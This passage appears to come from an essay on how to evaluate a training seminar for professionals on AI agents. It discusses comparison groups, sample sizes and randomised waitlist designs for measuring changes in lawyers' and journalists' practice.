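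The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Many companies had a reason to review their use of agents in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of break-ins. If the organisers had also questioned 19 similar people who did not attend, and 12 of them had changed something too, the seminar would appear to have added 16 percentage points, not 79. The 95% interval for that difference would run from about −13 to +41 points, which is consistent with the seminar having no effect or being several times as effective as a typical medical course.

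To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in medicine, a rise from 50% to 57%, researchers would need about 800 people who took the course and 800 who didn't. Training 800 people would take more than 40 seminars of 19. Ordinary CPD could reach that many. If a state bar made a session on citations compulsory, it could invite a randomly chosen half of its members a year before the rest, and compare how many in each half were caught citing invented cases. Few lawyers are caught doing this, so the trial would need a great many members, but none of them would have to fill in a questionnaire.

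The organisers of a small seminar would do better to test a skill they expect to improve a lot. They could accept 40 suitable applicants, draw lots for who attends in the spring and who waits until the autumn, and send everyone the same flawed vendor contract after the spring seminar. Lawyers who did not know who had attended would mark the answers. If 80% of attendees found the main weakness, compared with 40% of those still waiting, about 20 people in each group would be just enough to detect the difference most of the time.

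This would show only what participants can do when someone hands them a problem. To find out what they do at work, the organisers could ask both groups a few months later for the AI clauses in their latest contract, with names and prices removed. Some employers would refuse, and the waiting group would have to wait longer for training. Journalists would be easier to study because their work is public. Researchers could compare articles by trained and untrained reporters on the same incident, checking how often each group kept the hedges in the original statements.
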